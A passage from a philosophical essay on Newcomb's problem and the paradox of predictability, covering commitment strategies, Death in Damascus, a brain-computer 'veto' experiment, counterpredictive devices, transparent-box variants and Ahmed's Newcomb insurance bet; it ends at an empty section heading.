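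A commitment that binds a player during the examination and then lapses won't help her get $1,001,000. Suppose she signs a contract that expires an hour after the predictor seals the box. A predictor that reads the contract can also read the expiry date, so it can foresee her switch just as it could if she had planned to switch without a contract.

Forgetting is more promising, because it would remove the plan from the mind that the predictor examines. Kavka's rules exclude it, but a Newcomb player might arrange to forget her plan before the examination and remember it afterwards. She would have to leave the plan in a note or with a friend who will advise her later. Whether she outsmarts the predictor depends on whether it also examined the note or the friend.

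### When the player makes her choice

So far we have assumed that the player makes her choice in front of the boxes. Several writers think she makes it much earlier, which would leave her nothing to change her mind about.

If people had to submit programs to play Newcomb's problem for them, and the predictor would read the code before filling the box, everyone would submit a program that takes one box. They would make their decision when they wrote the program, which would only carry it out. Some people conclude that a perfect predictor puts a human player in the same position. On this view, her last real decision came before the scan, perhaps on the day she last thought about such problems and made up her mind. If she later reaches for both boxes, she was a two-boxer all along, whatever she believed about herself.

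This is right about players who fool themselves. Someone who has always said that one-boxing is correct, but who would take the extra $1,000 as soon as the predictor had left, never held that view. But the comparison with a program doesn't show that a person has no decision left to make. Nobody wrote the player's code and submitted it for her, so there may have been no earlier moment at which anyone decided. Even if her state at the scan determines what she will do, it does so through the thinking she does afterwards, just as a calculator's circuits determine what it will display for 417 × 38 by doing the multiplication.

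Spohn's *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* gives a more careful version, which aims to show that causal theorists should take one box. He separates the decision from the act that carries it out. In the usual picture, some earlier feature of the player influences both the forecast and her decision, and the decision influences only the act, so two-boxing is the better choice. Spohn suggests that the decision may instead come early enough to influence both the forecast and the act. A player who knows this should decide on one box, because her decision helps to put the million in it.

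Spohn treats the toxin puzzle in the same way. In his version, the scientist wants you to be decided before midnight, and for Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider. So you decide to drink the toxin, collect the money and drink it the next day without reconsidering. Spohn disagrees here with Kavka, who thinks that having no reason to drink will stop you from forming the intention. Spohn's answer requires a person who can refuse to reconsider even when reconsidering would spare her a day's illness.

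Newcomb's problem is harder for Spohn's account, as he admits, because a player may first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Spohn says that she may have been committed to one-boxing "all along" without having thought about it, just as you have believed for years that there are no polar bears in Africa, though you may never have asked yourself the question. He says this may be the weak part of his account, and it does look weak. Anyone who knows a little about polar bears will answer that question at once, and the same way every time, but Newcomb's problem takes long reflection, and people who reflect on it for years end up on both sides. Spohn reports that he was an ardent two-boxer from 1976 until a few years before he wrote the paper.

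Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, try to repair this weakness by treating a decision as a process rather than a moment. They compare it to a golf swing. The follow-through can't affect the ball, which has already left the club, but a golfer can't reliably produce the first half of a good swing without the second. If a golfer with a sore shoulder decides to swing hard and stop as soon as she has hit the ball, because the rest makes no difference to it, she will keep hitting bad shots. In the same way, they argue, a player who doesn't mean to follow through on one-boxing will not look like a one-boxer to the predictor.

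Viger and colleagues allow that a player may change her mind several times after the examination. They also describe a player who tries to exploit her own sincerity. She convinces herself that she will take one box, then reasons that if she was convinced, the predictor must have been too, and takes both. They reply that this player would also show signs of what she was going to do. If everybody used her strategy, a predictor with 99% accuracy would still be right 99% of the time.

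Neal rejects both accounts because he thinks they contradict the common-sense view that people can reconsider an opinion and reach quite a different conclusion. In his version of the game, players may have thought about the boxes before entering the room where they choose, but they are free to think again.

Neal is right that people change their minds. Viger and colleagues make too much of coherence when they suggest that a committed one-boxer who switched at the last instant would be irrational, since she might have found a better argument. But a genuine change of mind can still be predictable. The golf swing illustrates this. A golfer who plans to stop her swing short will spoil the shot, but if someone unexpectedly grabs her arm after the ball has gone, the ball flies just as well. To judge a claimed change of mind, we need to know what prompted it and whether the predictor could have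 examined that cause beforehand.

Suppose a player sincerely favors one-boxing when the predictor examines her. Later, working alone, she goes through the dominance argument, finds no fault in it, and takes both boxes. If the predictor recorded only her opinions, it forecast one-boxing, and she has outsmarted it. But she received no new information from outside, so everything that changed her mind was already in her head at the examination. A predictor that could follow her reasoning forward would have foreseen that she would reach the argument and accept it, and the opaque box would be empty.

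Even in the first case, she succeeded only because she hadn't planned to switch. A player who tries to copy her will go into the examination with a plan to switch.

### Death in Damascus

In an old story, a servant meets Death in the market at Baghdad and flees to Samarra. Death is surprised to have seen him in Baghdad, because their appointment that night is in Samarra. Slezak uses W. Somerset Maugham's version of the story to argue against Burgess. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had turned another version into a decision problem in 1978, with Damascus and Aleppo as the cities.

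In their version, a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions of where people will be. The man will die if he is in the city named in the book and live if he is in the other, but he doesn't know which city the book names.

Suppose the predictions are right 90% of the time, and let a be the man's own probability that he will end up in Aleppo. His probability that Death will be in Aleppo is then

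0.9 × a + 0.1 × (1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a.

If he is certain that he will go to Aleppo, he should think there is a 90% chance that Death will be there, so by causal decision theory he should go to Damascus instead. But once he has settled on Damascus, the chance that Death will be in Aleppo falls to 10%, and Aleppo looks safer. Whichever city he settles on, he then has a reason to switch to the other. A causal decision theorist doesn't have this problem in Newcomb's problem, because she expects two-boxing to get her $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever she believes about the box's contents.

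The book contains a prediction of the city where he will finally be, whatever plans he makes along the way. However often he switches, that prediction is right nine times out of ten, unless he can leave the choice to something Death can't predict, such as a coin. Each switch still feels like an escape, because it takes him away from the city where he has just concluded that Death will be. A plan to double-bluff a predictor who forecasts the act fails in the same way.

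The man in Damascus would escape Death if the appointment book didn't account for how he would react to the news that Death was coming. Suppose whoever compiled it had examined him a month earlier, when he had no thought of leaving Damascus, and had ignored anything that might happen to him later. The book would list Damascus, the news would frighten him into going to Aleppo, and he would live. In Gibbard and Harper's problem, the prediction accounts for his fear, his flight to Aleppo and any change of mind on the way.

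### Cancelling a movement that a computer has predicted

*The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2016) reports a contest of this kind, described as a "duel" between a person and a computer. In the second or so before a voluntary movement, electrical activity called the readiness potential builds up over the parts of the brain that control movement. The researchers asked whether people can still cancel a movement after the readiness potential has begun to build.

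In the experiment described in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, participants waited about two seconds after a green light and could then press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red light told them to stop. In the first stage, the red light came on at random while the researchers recorded brain activity from the scalp and used the recordings to train a computer to recognise when a participant was about to move. In the second, the computer turned on the red light when it detected a coming movement. In the third, the participants knew what the computer was doing and tried to move without being detected.

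People could often stop in time. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016), a review co-authored by Schultze-Kraft, reports that the readiness potential began more than 1,000 milliseconds before the muscles became active. Participants hardly ever moved if the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active, but they couldn't help moving if it came on later. The researchers call this threshold the point of no return. It probably varies from one movement to the next, and *Probing for Intentions* cites an earlier estimate of about 130 milliseconds.

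When the red light came on and the participant didn't move, the participant might have cancelled a movement, or the computer might have raised a false alarm. The researchers checked this in two ways. In 40% of the trials in the last two stages, the computer recorded its prediction silently and left the light off until the participant pressed the button. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement, early enough for people to cancel it. The researchers also looked for a second sign of preparation, a drop in certain brain rhythms that has a different source from the readiness potential. They found it in the doubtful trials but not in trials where the light had come on at random, so at least some of the doubtful trials were real cancellations.

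A participant who cancelled her movement proved the computer's prediction wrong, but she didn't outsmart it, because she earned points only by pressing the button before the light came on. The computer also prompted her to change her mind. It predicted a movement from the state of her brain, then turned on a red light that gave her a reason to stop. We can't tell from the silent trials how often people would have cancelled without the light, because each of those trials continued until the participant pressed the button.

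Some people see the power to cancel a movement as a kind of freedom that can't be predicted. *New paper on “free won’t” and its relevance to “free will”* (2016), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, objects that deciding not to act is also a decision, and that brain scans might predict it too. The experiment doesn't settle this, because its computer was set up to detect movements, not cancellations.

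Slezak thinks that brain signals like these could provide a real Newcomb predictor. A computer would read the signal about 400 milliseconds before the player was conscious of deciding, and in that interval the million would either go into the box or be left out. The Berlin experiment doesn't show that this would work, since its computer predicted whether and when people would move, not which of two things they would choose. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* also cites experiments suggesting that the readiness potential is missing when people make deliberate choices rather than arbitrary ones, and most people would deliberate over a million dollars.

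Neal has a more basic objection to a later version of Slezak's proposal, calling it "ridiculous" to allow less than half a second between the prediction and the choice. Slezak's player does nearly all her thinking before the computer reads the signal, so her deliberation can help put the million in the box. Even a causal theorist would therefore have good reason to decide on one box.

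## Learning the prediction before you choose

In the Berlin experiment, a red light showed participants what the computer had predicted. A player in Newcomb's problem normally gets no such signal. Neal's conditions for the game allow her to know the predictor's method, but not the prediction. If she knew the prediction, she could do the opposite. Nobody can correctly predict the choice of a player who does this and also tell her the prediction beforehand, but that doesn't show that she gains anything by doing the opposite.

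### A machine that does the opposite

A very simple machine can do the same thing. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that has a red light and a green light and accepts forecasts of which one it will flash. If someone enters "red," it flashes green, and vice versa. Ismael calls this a counterpredictive device, meaning one that does the opposite of any forecast of its behaviour that it receives. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, writes one as a short computer program. The user enters a prediction of whether the program will choose "true" or "false," and the program prints the other word.

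Anyone who reads the device's program knows exactly what the device will do with each input, but nobody can enter a correct forecast. Let P be the forecast someone enters and X be what the device then does.

The device works as designed: X = not-P

The forecast is right: X = P

Both can hold only if P = not-P, and neither red nor green satisfies that. Better data or a faster computer would not help, because the proof doesn't depend on how the forecaster arrived at P.

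A forecast that never reaches the device can easily be right. Suppose Anna has to enter a forecast, and Ben sees her enter "red." He writes "green" on a slip of paper, puts it in his pocket, and is right. Anna could do just as well by entering "red" and betting on green. She knows what the device will do, but she can't enter a correct forecast. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) makes the same point about a predictor that announces a default forecast whenever it can't find a correct one. Everyone, including the predictor, can foresee that the default will be wrong.

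Rummens and Cuypers also describe the reverse case, a "fatalist mechanism" that does whatever the forecast says, so that every announced forecast of it is right. In general, if f is the rule that turns an announced forecast into an action, the forecast is right when

P = f(P).

Rummens and Cuypers seem too pessimistic in thinking that equations of this kind usually have no solution. With two possible actions, A and B, there are only four rules: always do A, always do B, do what was forecast, or do the opposite. Only the last has no solution. With more actions, the share of rules that allow at least one correct announcement falls, but never below 63%. Counting rules doesn't tell us how often people follow each one, but few people are contrary all the time. As they say themselves, someone who hears a forecast that he will help his neighbour fix a shed may see no good reason not to.

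### Working out the forecast for yourself

A player might work out the prediction without being told. If she knows that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody with a large head, she can learn its forecast for her by measuring her head.

The philosopher Michael Scriven presented a more ambitious version of this idea in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). In his version, the person who wants to avoid prediction has the same information as the predictor and can calculate just as well, so she works out the forecast and does something else. Scriven concluded that their shared information must imply either the wrong choice or no choice at all. If so, human behaviour would be unpredictable even in a deterministic world, where the laws of nature and earlier conditions together fix everything that happens.

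The following year, David Lewis, the two-boxer of earlier sections, and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. As Rummens and Cuypers describe the reply, the outcome depends on speed. The predictor and the person being predicted each have to work out what the other will calculate. She can change her plan to oppose each new forecast, and the predictor then has to forecast the new plan. Whoever calculates faster will be ahead when the time comes to act.

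This is a good answer to Scriven, whose avoider has to reproduce the predictor's calculation before she can oppose the result. It doesn't work against the box with two lights, which has nothing to calculate because the predictor gives it the forecast. Rummens and Cuypers rule out the race by requiring the predictor to announce its forecast at a fixed time, early enough for the device to respond. Without this requirement, a fast predictor could win by waiting until the device could no longer react, though Rummens and Cuypers doubt that this would count as prediction. The Berlin computer could have won this way by not turning on the light until the point of no return.

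Rummens and Cuypers think Scriven's real mistake was to confuse what the information implies with what a predictor can announce. An observer outside the universe who knew its laws and its state at some earlier time could deduce that the predictor will announce "red" and that the device will flash green. Her deduction is not an event in the universe, so the device can't respond to it. To calculate her forecast and act against it, the device would have to do the opposite of what it actually does.

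They call this *external* predictability and contrast it with *embedded* predictability, where the predictor is part of the universe. In a deterministic universe, the laws and the earlier state already fix both what an embedded predictor will announce and what the device will do. Requiring the two to match adds a third equation without a third unknown, so there may be no solution. For an outside observer, the third equation comes with a new unknown, her own forecast, which she can always choose to match what the device will do.

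Izolda Takács draws a stronger conclusion from the same paradox. She argues that no omniscient predictor could exist, even in a Platonic sense, and that determinism therefore contradicts itself. The outside observer is a good reason to reject this. The device only prevents anyone from announcing a correct prediction to it, and an omniscient predictor could know what the device will do without telling it.

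Astronomers and Newcomb's predictor are both part of the universe they make predictions about. Astronomers can still predict Jupiter's position because their calculations have no noticeable effect on its orbit. The forecast in Newcomb's problem does have a physical effect, because it determines whether the million goes into the box, but the box is opaque, so the player can't respond to that effect before she chooses. If she can see through the lid, or work out the forecast from measurements, the forecast can influence her choice.

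### Why the forecaster has to fail

In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of everything in the universe, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Suppose this intelligence has to enter a forecast into the box with two lights. If the world is deterministic, it is hard to see how the intelligence could be wrong, but it is also hard to see how such a simple device could fail. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

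Ismael answers, first, that determinism doesn't guarantee that anyone inside the universe could know what Laplace's intelligence knows. However many facts a forecaster collected, it couldn't tell from them that the collection was complete, and something it had missed might still interfere. Like George Fredericks, she adds that signals from some influences can't have reached the forecaster yet. Second, she argues that an announced forecast is one of the causes of the event it describes. For example, published election forecasts affect who turns out to vote. The device is a special case because it ensures that announcing any forecast makes that forecast false.

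The claim about causes explains the paradox better. Distant influences rarely affect a box of lights on a table, and Ben could predict the lights without knowing the state of the universe. Anna had the same information as Ben and failed only because the device responded to what she entered.

Chris Dorst objects to the claim about knowledge on different grounds in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* (2022). He points out that the forecaster could guess whatever it can't know. Suppose a physicist, Avi, guesses the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe at some past time. Her colleague Trey plans to use her guess to calculate which light the device will flash, and to enter the answer. If he calculates correctly and the device works, the forecast will be wrong, so Avi's guess must have been wrong too. Dorst thinks Avi should lose confidence in her guess as soon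 as she hears of the plan, and that she has a reason to bake Trey cookies so that he drops the plan. This is very odd if the guess is about things that are already settled.

Dorst explains this by arguing that the laws are not settled yet. He defends *Humeanism* about laws, the view that the laws of nature are summaries of everything that happens, past and future. He compares them to a melody, which depends on all its notes. Trey's forecast and the light that follows are part of what the laws summarise, so they help to make Avi's guess wrong. This solution also requires that there are no facts yet about the future, which Dorst admits looks incompatible with some of our best physical theories.

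That is a lot to accept in order to explain a box with two lights. According to Dorst, Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joaquin argue that the impossibility needs no explanation. Dorst agrees that we could stop there, though he would prefer to have an explanation. He also reports that in 2021 Victor Gijsbers looked for one in Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, we could write a second program that uses it to predict whether the second program will stop, and then does the opposite.

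Syrakos thinks that this comparison misled Gijsbers. We can find out what state a program will be in after a million steps by running it for a million steps. Turing's problem arises because a program might run for ever, whereas the device flashes its light at a known time. The proofs use the same trick, but the limit Turing found doesn't explain why Anna fails.

Syrakos's own explanation is much simpler. He imagines a row of five dominoes, with the first about to fall. A heavy block can go in either a near slot, where it props up the last domino, or a far slot, where it lets the last domino fall. The forecaster has to put the block in the near slot to predict that the last domino will fall, and in the far slot to predict that it will stand, so every forecast is wrong. Without the talk of forecasting, the task is either to prop up the domino and have it fall, or to leave it unsupported and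 have it stand. Syrakos concludes that the paradox shows only that nobody can make a prediction while acting to refute it.

He then replaces the forecaster with a computer that simulates everything in the room, including itself. It calculates moment by moment until the point when its own mechanical arm will move the block. It can't continue without determining which slot the arm will use, but that depends on the result of the unfinished calculation. Whether it assumes that the domino will fall or stand, it calculates the opposite.

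This also answers Dorst's puzzle about Avi. She can stay confident, because her guess can be perfectly correct even though Trey can't calculate the answer from it. A correct calculation would have to include what he enters into the device, which depends on the answer he is trying to find. If he leaves out his own input, he omits one of the causes.

### Both boxes transparent

In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor follows the usual rule, but now the player can see whether the million is there. The box that may hold the million therefore works like an announcement, and a player's policy has to say what she will do in each case. The four possible policies correspond to the four rules for responding to a forecast:

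| Policy | If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Which forecast would be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | Takes one: $1,000,000 | Takes one: $0 | One-boxing only |
| Always two-box | Takes both: $1,001,000 | Takes both: $1,000 | Two-boxing only |
| Match what she sees | Takes one: $1,000,000 | Takes both: $1,000 | Either |
| Oppose what she sees | Takes both: $1,001,000 | Takes one: $0 | Neither |

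Suppose the predictor knows the player's policy and wants to be right. If she always takes one box, the predictor has to fill it, and she gets $1,000,000. To follow this policy, she must be willing to take an empty box and leave $1,000 behind in plain view. She will never have to do so, because her willingness would make a forecast of two-boxing wrong. If she always takes both, the predictor leaves the box empty and she gets $1,000.

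The matching player is less secure because the predictor can be right by filling the box or by leaving it empty. She may get $1,000,000 or $1,000, depending on which the predictor prefers. Her choices also can't show how skilled the predictor is. If all the earlier players matched what they saw, a predictor who filled the box by tossing a coin would have a perfect record. In the transparent game, a long run of correct forecasts is therefore evidence of skill only if we know something about the players' policies.

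Evidential and causal decision theory also give the same recommendation once the player can see the money. If she sees the million, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that it is missing, so under both theories two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If she sees an empty box, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing otherwise. Followers of either theory therefore always take both boxes, and a predictor who knows this leaves out the million, so they get only $1,000.

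An evidential theorist would therefore be better off if she couldn't look. If R is 0.9 in both versions of the game, a blindfold she couldn't remove would be worth up to $799,000 to her before the examination, as much as the contract was worth to the causal theorist.

### Whether opposing the forecast is outsmarting it

A player who learns the prediction and does the opposite always makes it wrong, but she gains by this only if the box is full. If the box is empty, she gets nothing when she could have had $1,000.

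What she can expect depends on how often the predictor fills the box for someone like her. Let q be the probability that it does. Then the two policies that take both boxes on seeing the million are worth:

Oppose: q × $1,001,000

Always two-box: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000

For the same q, always taking both boxes is better than opposing the prediction she sees, unless the box is certain to be full. When the box is empty, opposing the prediction gains her only the satisfaction of making the predictor wrong, and it costs her $1,000. A committed one-boxer gets $1,000,000 from a predictor who knows that policy. To do better by opposing the prediction, she would need q to be above 0.999.

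A predictor who knows that she will do the opposite of whatever prediction she learns has no reason to be so generous. But the million depends on a correct forecast, and no forecast would be correct here, so the game needs another rule for this case. She gets $0 if the rule is to leave the box empty, an expected $500,500 if it is to toss a coin, and $1,001,000 if it is to fill the box.

It would be misleading to say that she outsmarts the predictor in the last case. The predictor knows that she will take both boxes and fills the box anyway because the rule requires it. Like Anna, who entered "red" and could have bet on green, the predictor displays a forecast that it knows to be wrong. The player benefits from a generous rule, which would not help someone who always took both boxes, because the predictor can forecast that person's choice correctly.

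Another way to complete the rules is to have the predictor forecast only what the player would do if she saw the million, and fill the box if she would take just that box. A player who opposes what she sees would take both boxes if she saw the million, so the predictor leaves the box empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The predictor isn't wrong, because it never forecast what she would do if she saw an empty box. A player who matches what she sees would take one box if she saw the million, so she gets $1,000,000.

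If the predictor must always be right about the act itself, no game can take place in which the player sees the prediction and carries out a policy of doing the opposite. Perhaps the predictor refuses to play with her, or she changes her mind at the last moment. Ismael compares this to stories about time travellers who set out to kill their grandfathers and slip on a banana peel. Nothing has to intervene to stop the player, because her success would contradict the assumption that the predictor is always right.

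A player has a better chance if the predictor expects the forecast to stay secret. Suppose the box is opaque again and an evidential theorist intends to take only that box. The predictor examines her, predicts that she will take one box and puts the million in it. Before she chooses, a cleaner who watched the predictor fill the box tells her the money is there. She believes him, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000.

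A predictor that forecast the act itself would have accounted for the cleaner. But if the predictor forecast only from the state it examined, and that state didn't include him, she has outsmarted it. She knew the forecast, deliberately took both boxes, and gained $1,000.

Now suppose another player hears this story and bribes the cleaner in advance. She plans to take one box if she hears nothing, and both if he tells her the million is there. A predictor that finds out about the bribe can foresee that she would take both boxes if the cleaner reported the million, so it leaves the million out. The cleaner tells her this, and she takes both boxes for $1,000, minus the bribe.

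## Changes to the game after the prediction

The cleaner gave the player information but did not change the game. Someone could also change the game while the player is deciding, by raising a prize, offering a bet or taking the money out of the opaque box. Neal's conditions rule out some of these changes, since nobody may alter the contents of either box after the predictor has filled them. But a proposed way to outsmart the predictor often depends on breaking such a condition. To judge such a proposal, we need to know whether the predictor forecast a choice in the new game or the old one, and whether the rule for filling the opaque box still makes sense.

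| What happens after the sealing | Was the forecast about this game? | Does the filling rule still fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the payoffs | Only if the predictor expected the new amounts | It names the same two acts, but they now lead to different prizes |
| Someone adds an option or a side bet | Only if the predictor expected the addition | It fits a side bet, but it doesn't cover a third option |
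| Someone tampers with the opaque box | Yes | The predictor followed it, but the contents no longer match the forecast |
| The predictor turns out to move after the player | There may have been no forecast | It now refers to the act itself, which the predictor has watched |

New prizes, options and bets, like the falling branch, can make a forecast based on the player's state when examined wrong, but not a forecast of the act itself. Tampering with the box can help a player against either kind of forecast, because it changes the contents without making the forecast wrong.

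### A larger prize in the transparent box

Suppose a player would take only the opaque box in the usual game. The predictor examines her, fills the boxes and seals the opaque one. The organiser then replaces the $1,000 in the transparent box with $400,000. The player changes her mind and takes both.

If the predictor foresaw the rise, it also foresaw that she would take both boxes, so it left the opaque box empty and she gets $400,000. If it didn't foresee the rise, it put the million in, and she gets $1,400,000. A player who takes one box despite the rise gets $1,000,000 either way, because the predictor expected her to take one box in both cases.

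| | Predictor foresaw the rise | Predictor didn't foresee the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both boxes after the rise | $400,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Takes one box in spite of it | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

She gains $400,000 by taking both if the predictor didn't know about the rise, and loses $600,000 if it did. Whether this is a good gamble depends on how likely she thinks it is that the predictor knew.

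It isn't obvious that the predictor made a mistake about the player who leaves with $1,400,000. It forecast that she would take one box if the transparent box held $1,000, and that is still true. Suppose a woman predicts that her husband will order the fish rather than the chicken. The waiter then announces that the chicken is half price, and he orders it. Her prediction was right for the menu she had read. Similarly, the player profited from a change that the forecast didn't cover. The player can say that she outsmarted the predictor only if it claimed to predict which boxes she would take no matter what anyone put in them.

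Evidential decision theory's recommendation depends on whether the prediction took the rise into account. With K at $400,000 and R at 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $500,000, so an evidential theorist who thinks the predictor's usual accuracy still applies takes one box. But the predictor's record comes from games whose prizes stayed the same. If she is sure that nobody foresaw the rise, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that the opaque box is empty. There is a 90% chance that the predictor correctly predicted she would take one box for the original prizes, so two-boxing is worth $1,300,000 and both theories recommend it.

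A rise in the amount in the transparent box can also make a commitment ineffective, such as the causal theorist's contract to pay a friend $5,000 if she took both boxes. If the transparent box now holds $400,000, she will take both boxes and pay the friend. She leaves with $1,395,000 if the opaque box holds $1,000,000. A predictor that read her contract could work out how large a rise would lead her to take both boxes, but not whether there would be one.

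The same kind of gap can hurt a player. Suppose the predictor expects a causal theorist to take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. The organiser then announces a $5,000 fine for taking both. By her theory, taking both is now worth $4,000 less than taking only the opaque box, whatever it contains, so she takes only the opaque box and gets nothing. Without the fine, she would have taken both and received $1,000.

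### New options and tampering

An option added after the prediction can make the forecast neither right nor wrong, because the forecast covered only the original options. Suppose the organiser adds a third box containing $500,000, which the player may take instead of the other two. A causal theorist who expects the opaque box to be empty will take the third box. The predictor had forecast that she would take both of the original boxes, and she has taken neither. She is much richer because the organiser added the box, and her gain didn't depend on the predictor being wrong.

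The timing of the new option also matters. Suppose a player takes only the opaque box, finds the million, and is about to leave when the organiser offers her the transparent box too. If she didn't know the offer was coming, she gets $1,001,000 and the predictor was right about her choice. If she knew that the organiser always makes this offer, she was in effect choosing both boxes, one after the other. A predictor that knew about the offer could reasonably have forecast two-boxing and left the opaque box empty.

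If the forecast covers the extra option, using that option can be an expensive mistake. Dmitri Gallow gives an example in a comment on Wolfgang Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. The player chooses one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange A for B, B for C, or C for A. The predictor has forecast which box she will end up with. It left that box empty, put $100 in the next one, and put a bill in the remaining one that requires her to pay $100.

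Suppose she has chosen A, and let x be her probability that she will keep it. The values under CDT are:

Keeping A: 100x − 100

Paying to exchange it for B: 100x − 60

Exchanging is always worth $40 more than keeping, so a causal theorist pays the $60. But the predictor foresaw the exchange, so box B is empty and she gets nothing for her money. Whichever box she starts with, the next one looks better to her, and she ends up $60 poorer than someone who kept their first box and whom the predictor expected to keep it.

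Tampering with the boxes, by contrast, leaves the forecasts accurate. Suppose an assistant shuffles the day's opaque boxes among the players after the predictor has sealed them, and then tells the players. Each player now has a box that the predictor prepared for someone else. Taking both boxes is no longer evidence that her opaque box is empty, so an evidential theorist takes both. If half the opaque boxes are full, her expected payoff is $501,000. A player whom the predictor expected to take both may receive a box meant for a one-boxer and leave with $1,001,000, but she hasn't outsmarted the predictor, because it forecast her choice correctly.

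### A bet on whether the predictor was right

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed adds a side bet to Newcomb's problem and calls it Newcomb insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the player must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Both bets are fair if R, the probability that the forecast was right, is 0.75, so a player who thinks R is higher should bet that it was right.

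The player knows about the bet when she chooses her boxes. Schwarz's earlier post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, works out what a causal theorist should do if she expects to bet on the predictor. If she is confident that it forecast one-boxing, she expects $125 from taking one box ($100 from the box and $25 from the bet) but only $25 from taking both (the same $100 minus a $75 loss on the bet). If she is confident that it forecast two-boxing, she expects $25 from taking both and a loss of $75 from taking one. Either way, she has reason to do what she thinks the predictor expected.

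The advice changes if she chooses both acts together as a single plan. There are four plans:

| Plan | Forecast of one-boxing | Forecast of two-boxing | Worth under EDT if R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet the forecast was right | $125 | −$75 | $85 |
| Take one, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet it was right | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 | $15 |

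Whatever the forecast was, the fourth plan pays $50 more than the first, and the second pays $50 more than the third. So CDT rules out the first and third plans, which both bet on the predictor, but a causal theorist who makes one decision at a time always follows one of them. Ahmed uses this against two-boxers who tell one-boxers that they could have done better, because he thinks the same complaint applies to this causal theorist.

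A causal theorist choosing between the two remaining plans has the same problem as the man in Damascus, because settling on either plan makes the other look better. Let p be her probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing. Taking one box and betting on an error is worth $75, and taking both and betting on an error is worth 200p − 25 dollars. Suppose R is 0.8. If she settles on one box, p is 0.8 and the two-box plan is worth $135. If she settles on both, p falls to 0.2 and the two-box plan is worth only $15, which is less than the $75 from the one-box plan.

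Schwarz replies that a player controls only the choice in front of her. When she chooses her boxes, she can't also place the later bet, so she should treat it much as she would treat somebody else's act. Likewise, two people who betray each other in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better if both had kept quiet, but neither could bring that about alone. This is a good defence of the causal theorist, but it means that her theory can recommend different acts depending on whether she can settle both choices at once.

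More control can even leave her worse off. Schwarz adds the option of tossing a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee. If she could fix both choices in advance, her only stable plan would be to toss the coin and bet on an error, which earns her $75 on average. She can expect $125 if she makes the choices separately and settles on one box.

Even with the bet fixed, causal theorists disagree about which boxes to take. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, lists their four answers to cases where each option is best if the predictor forecast it. Some compare only the payoffs from correct forecasts, here $125 against $25, and take one box. Schwarz prefers this answer. Others, including Gallow, add up the two payoffs for each option and take the larger total, but here the totals tie at $50. A third group permits either choice. James Joyce thinks the answer depends on how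 likely the player thought each choice was when she began to deliberate.

None of this gives her a way to outsmart the predictor. The $175 goes to someone who takes both boxes after a forecast of one-boxing and bets that the forecast was wrong. A predictor that accounted for the bet would rarely make that mistake. Ahmed says the predictor neither knows nor cares about the bet, but Neal objects that it must know, because the prospect of a bet will change which boxes some people choose.

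If the organiser announces the bet only after the predictor has sealed the box, the predictor may not know about it. Suppose a player would never bother to take an empty transparent box, so the predictor forecasts one-boxing and puts in the $100. She then hears about the bet, takes both boxes and bets that the forecast was wrong. She gets $175 if the organiser judges the forecast by what she actually did. If he judges it by what she would have done without the bet, the forecast was right and she gets $75. The organiser can't settle the bet without choosing between these readings, whereas the $400,000 case doesn't require that choice.

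### Why Neal thinks this bet needs a mind-reader

Neal argues that nobody could stage Ahmed's version by ordinary means. An ordinary predictor groups people by facts such as age or grades and forecasts from what earlier players in the same group chose. The game requires a player who knows all her own thoughts to still believe that the forecast has a probability R of being right. This is plausible in the standard game, where few players hesitate for long, but less plausible in Newcomb insurance, where anyone who uses CDT to choose a whole plan will keep changing her mind.

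Neal imagines such a player with a button that switches a display between "1" and "2". A bell rings ten minutes before the number on the display becomes her choice, but she can't judge exactly when that moment will come. She presses the button each time the other plan looks better, so her final choice is effectively random.

The two plans are equally good when 200p − 25 = 75, that is, when p is ½. Let q be her probability of ending up with one box. If nobody can predict where the display will stop, her choice is independent of the forecast, and the probability that they match is

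pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½.

But the game requires an R above ¾. To reach that, the predictor would have to foresee when she will press the button, which might depend on a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. Neal concludes that even an accuracy of 0.8 would require the predictor to simulate her thoughts in detail.

The argument is convincing for players who choose a whole plan. It is less convincing for Schwarz's player, who expects to bet on the predictor and so has no reason to keep switching. Neal objects that her choice would then depend on her first guess about the forecast, which careful deliberation shouldn't allow. That may be a fault in her reasoning, but it wouldn't necessarily make her hard to predict.

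### Doubt about who moves first

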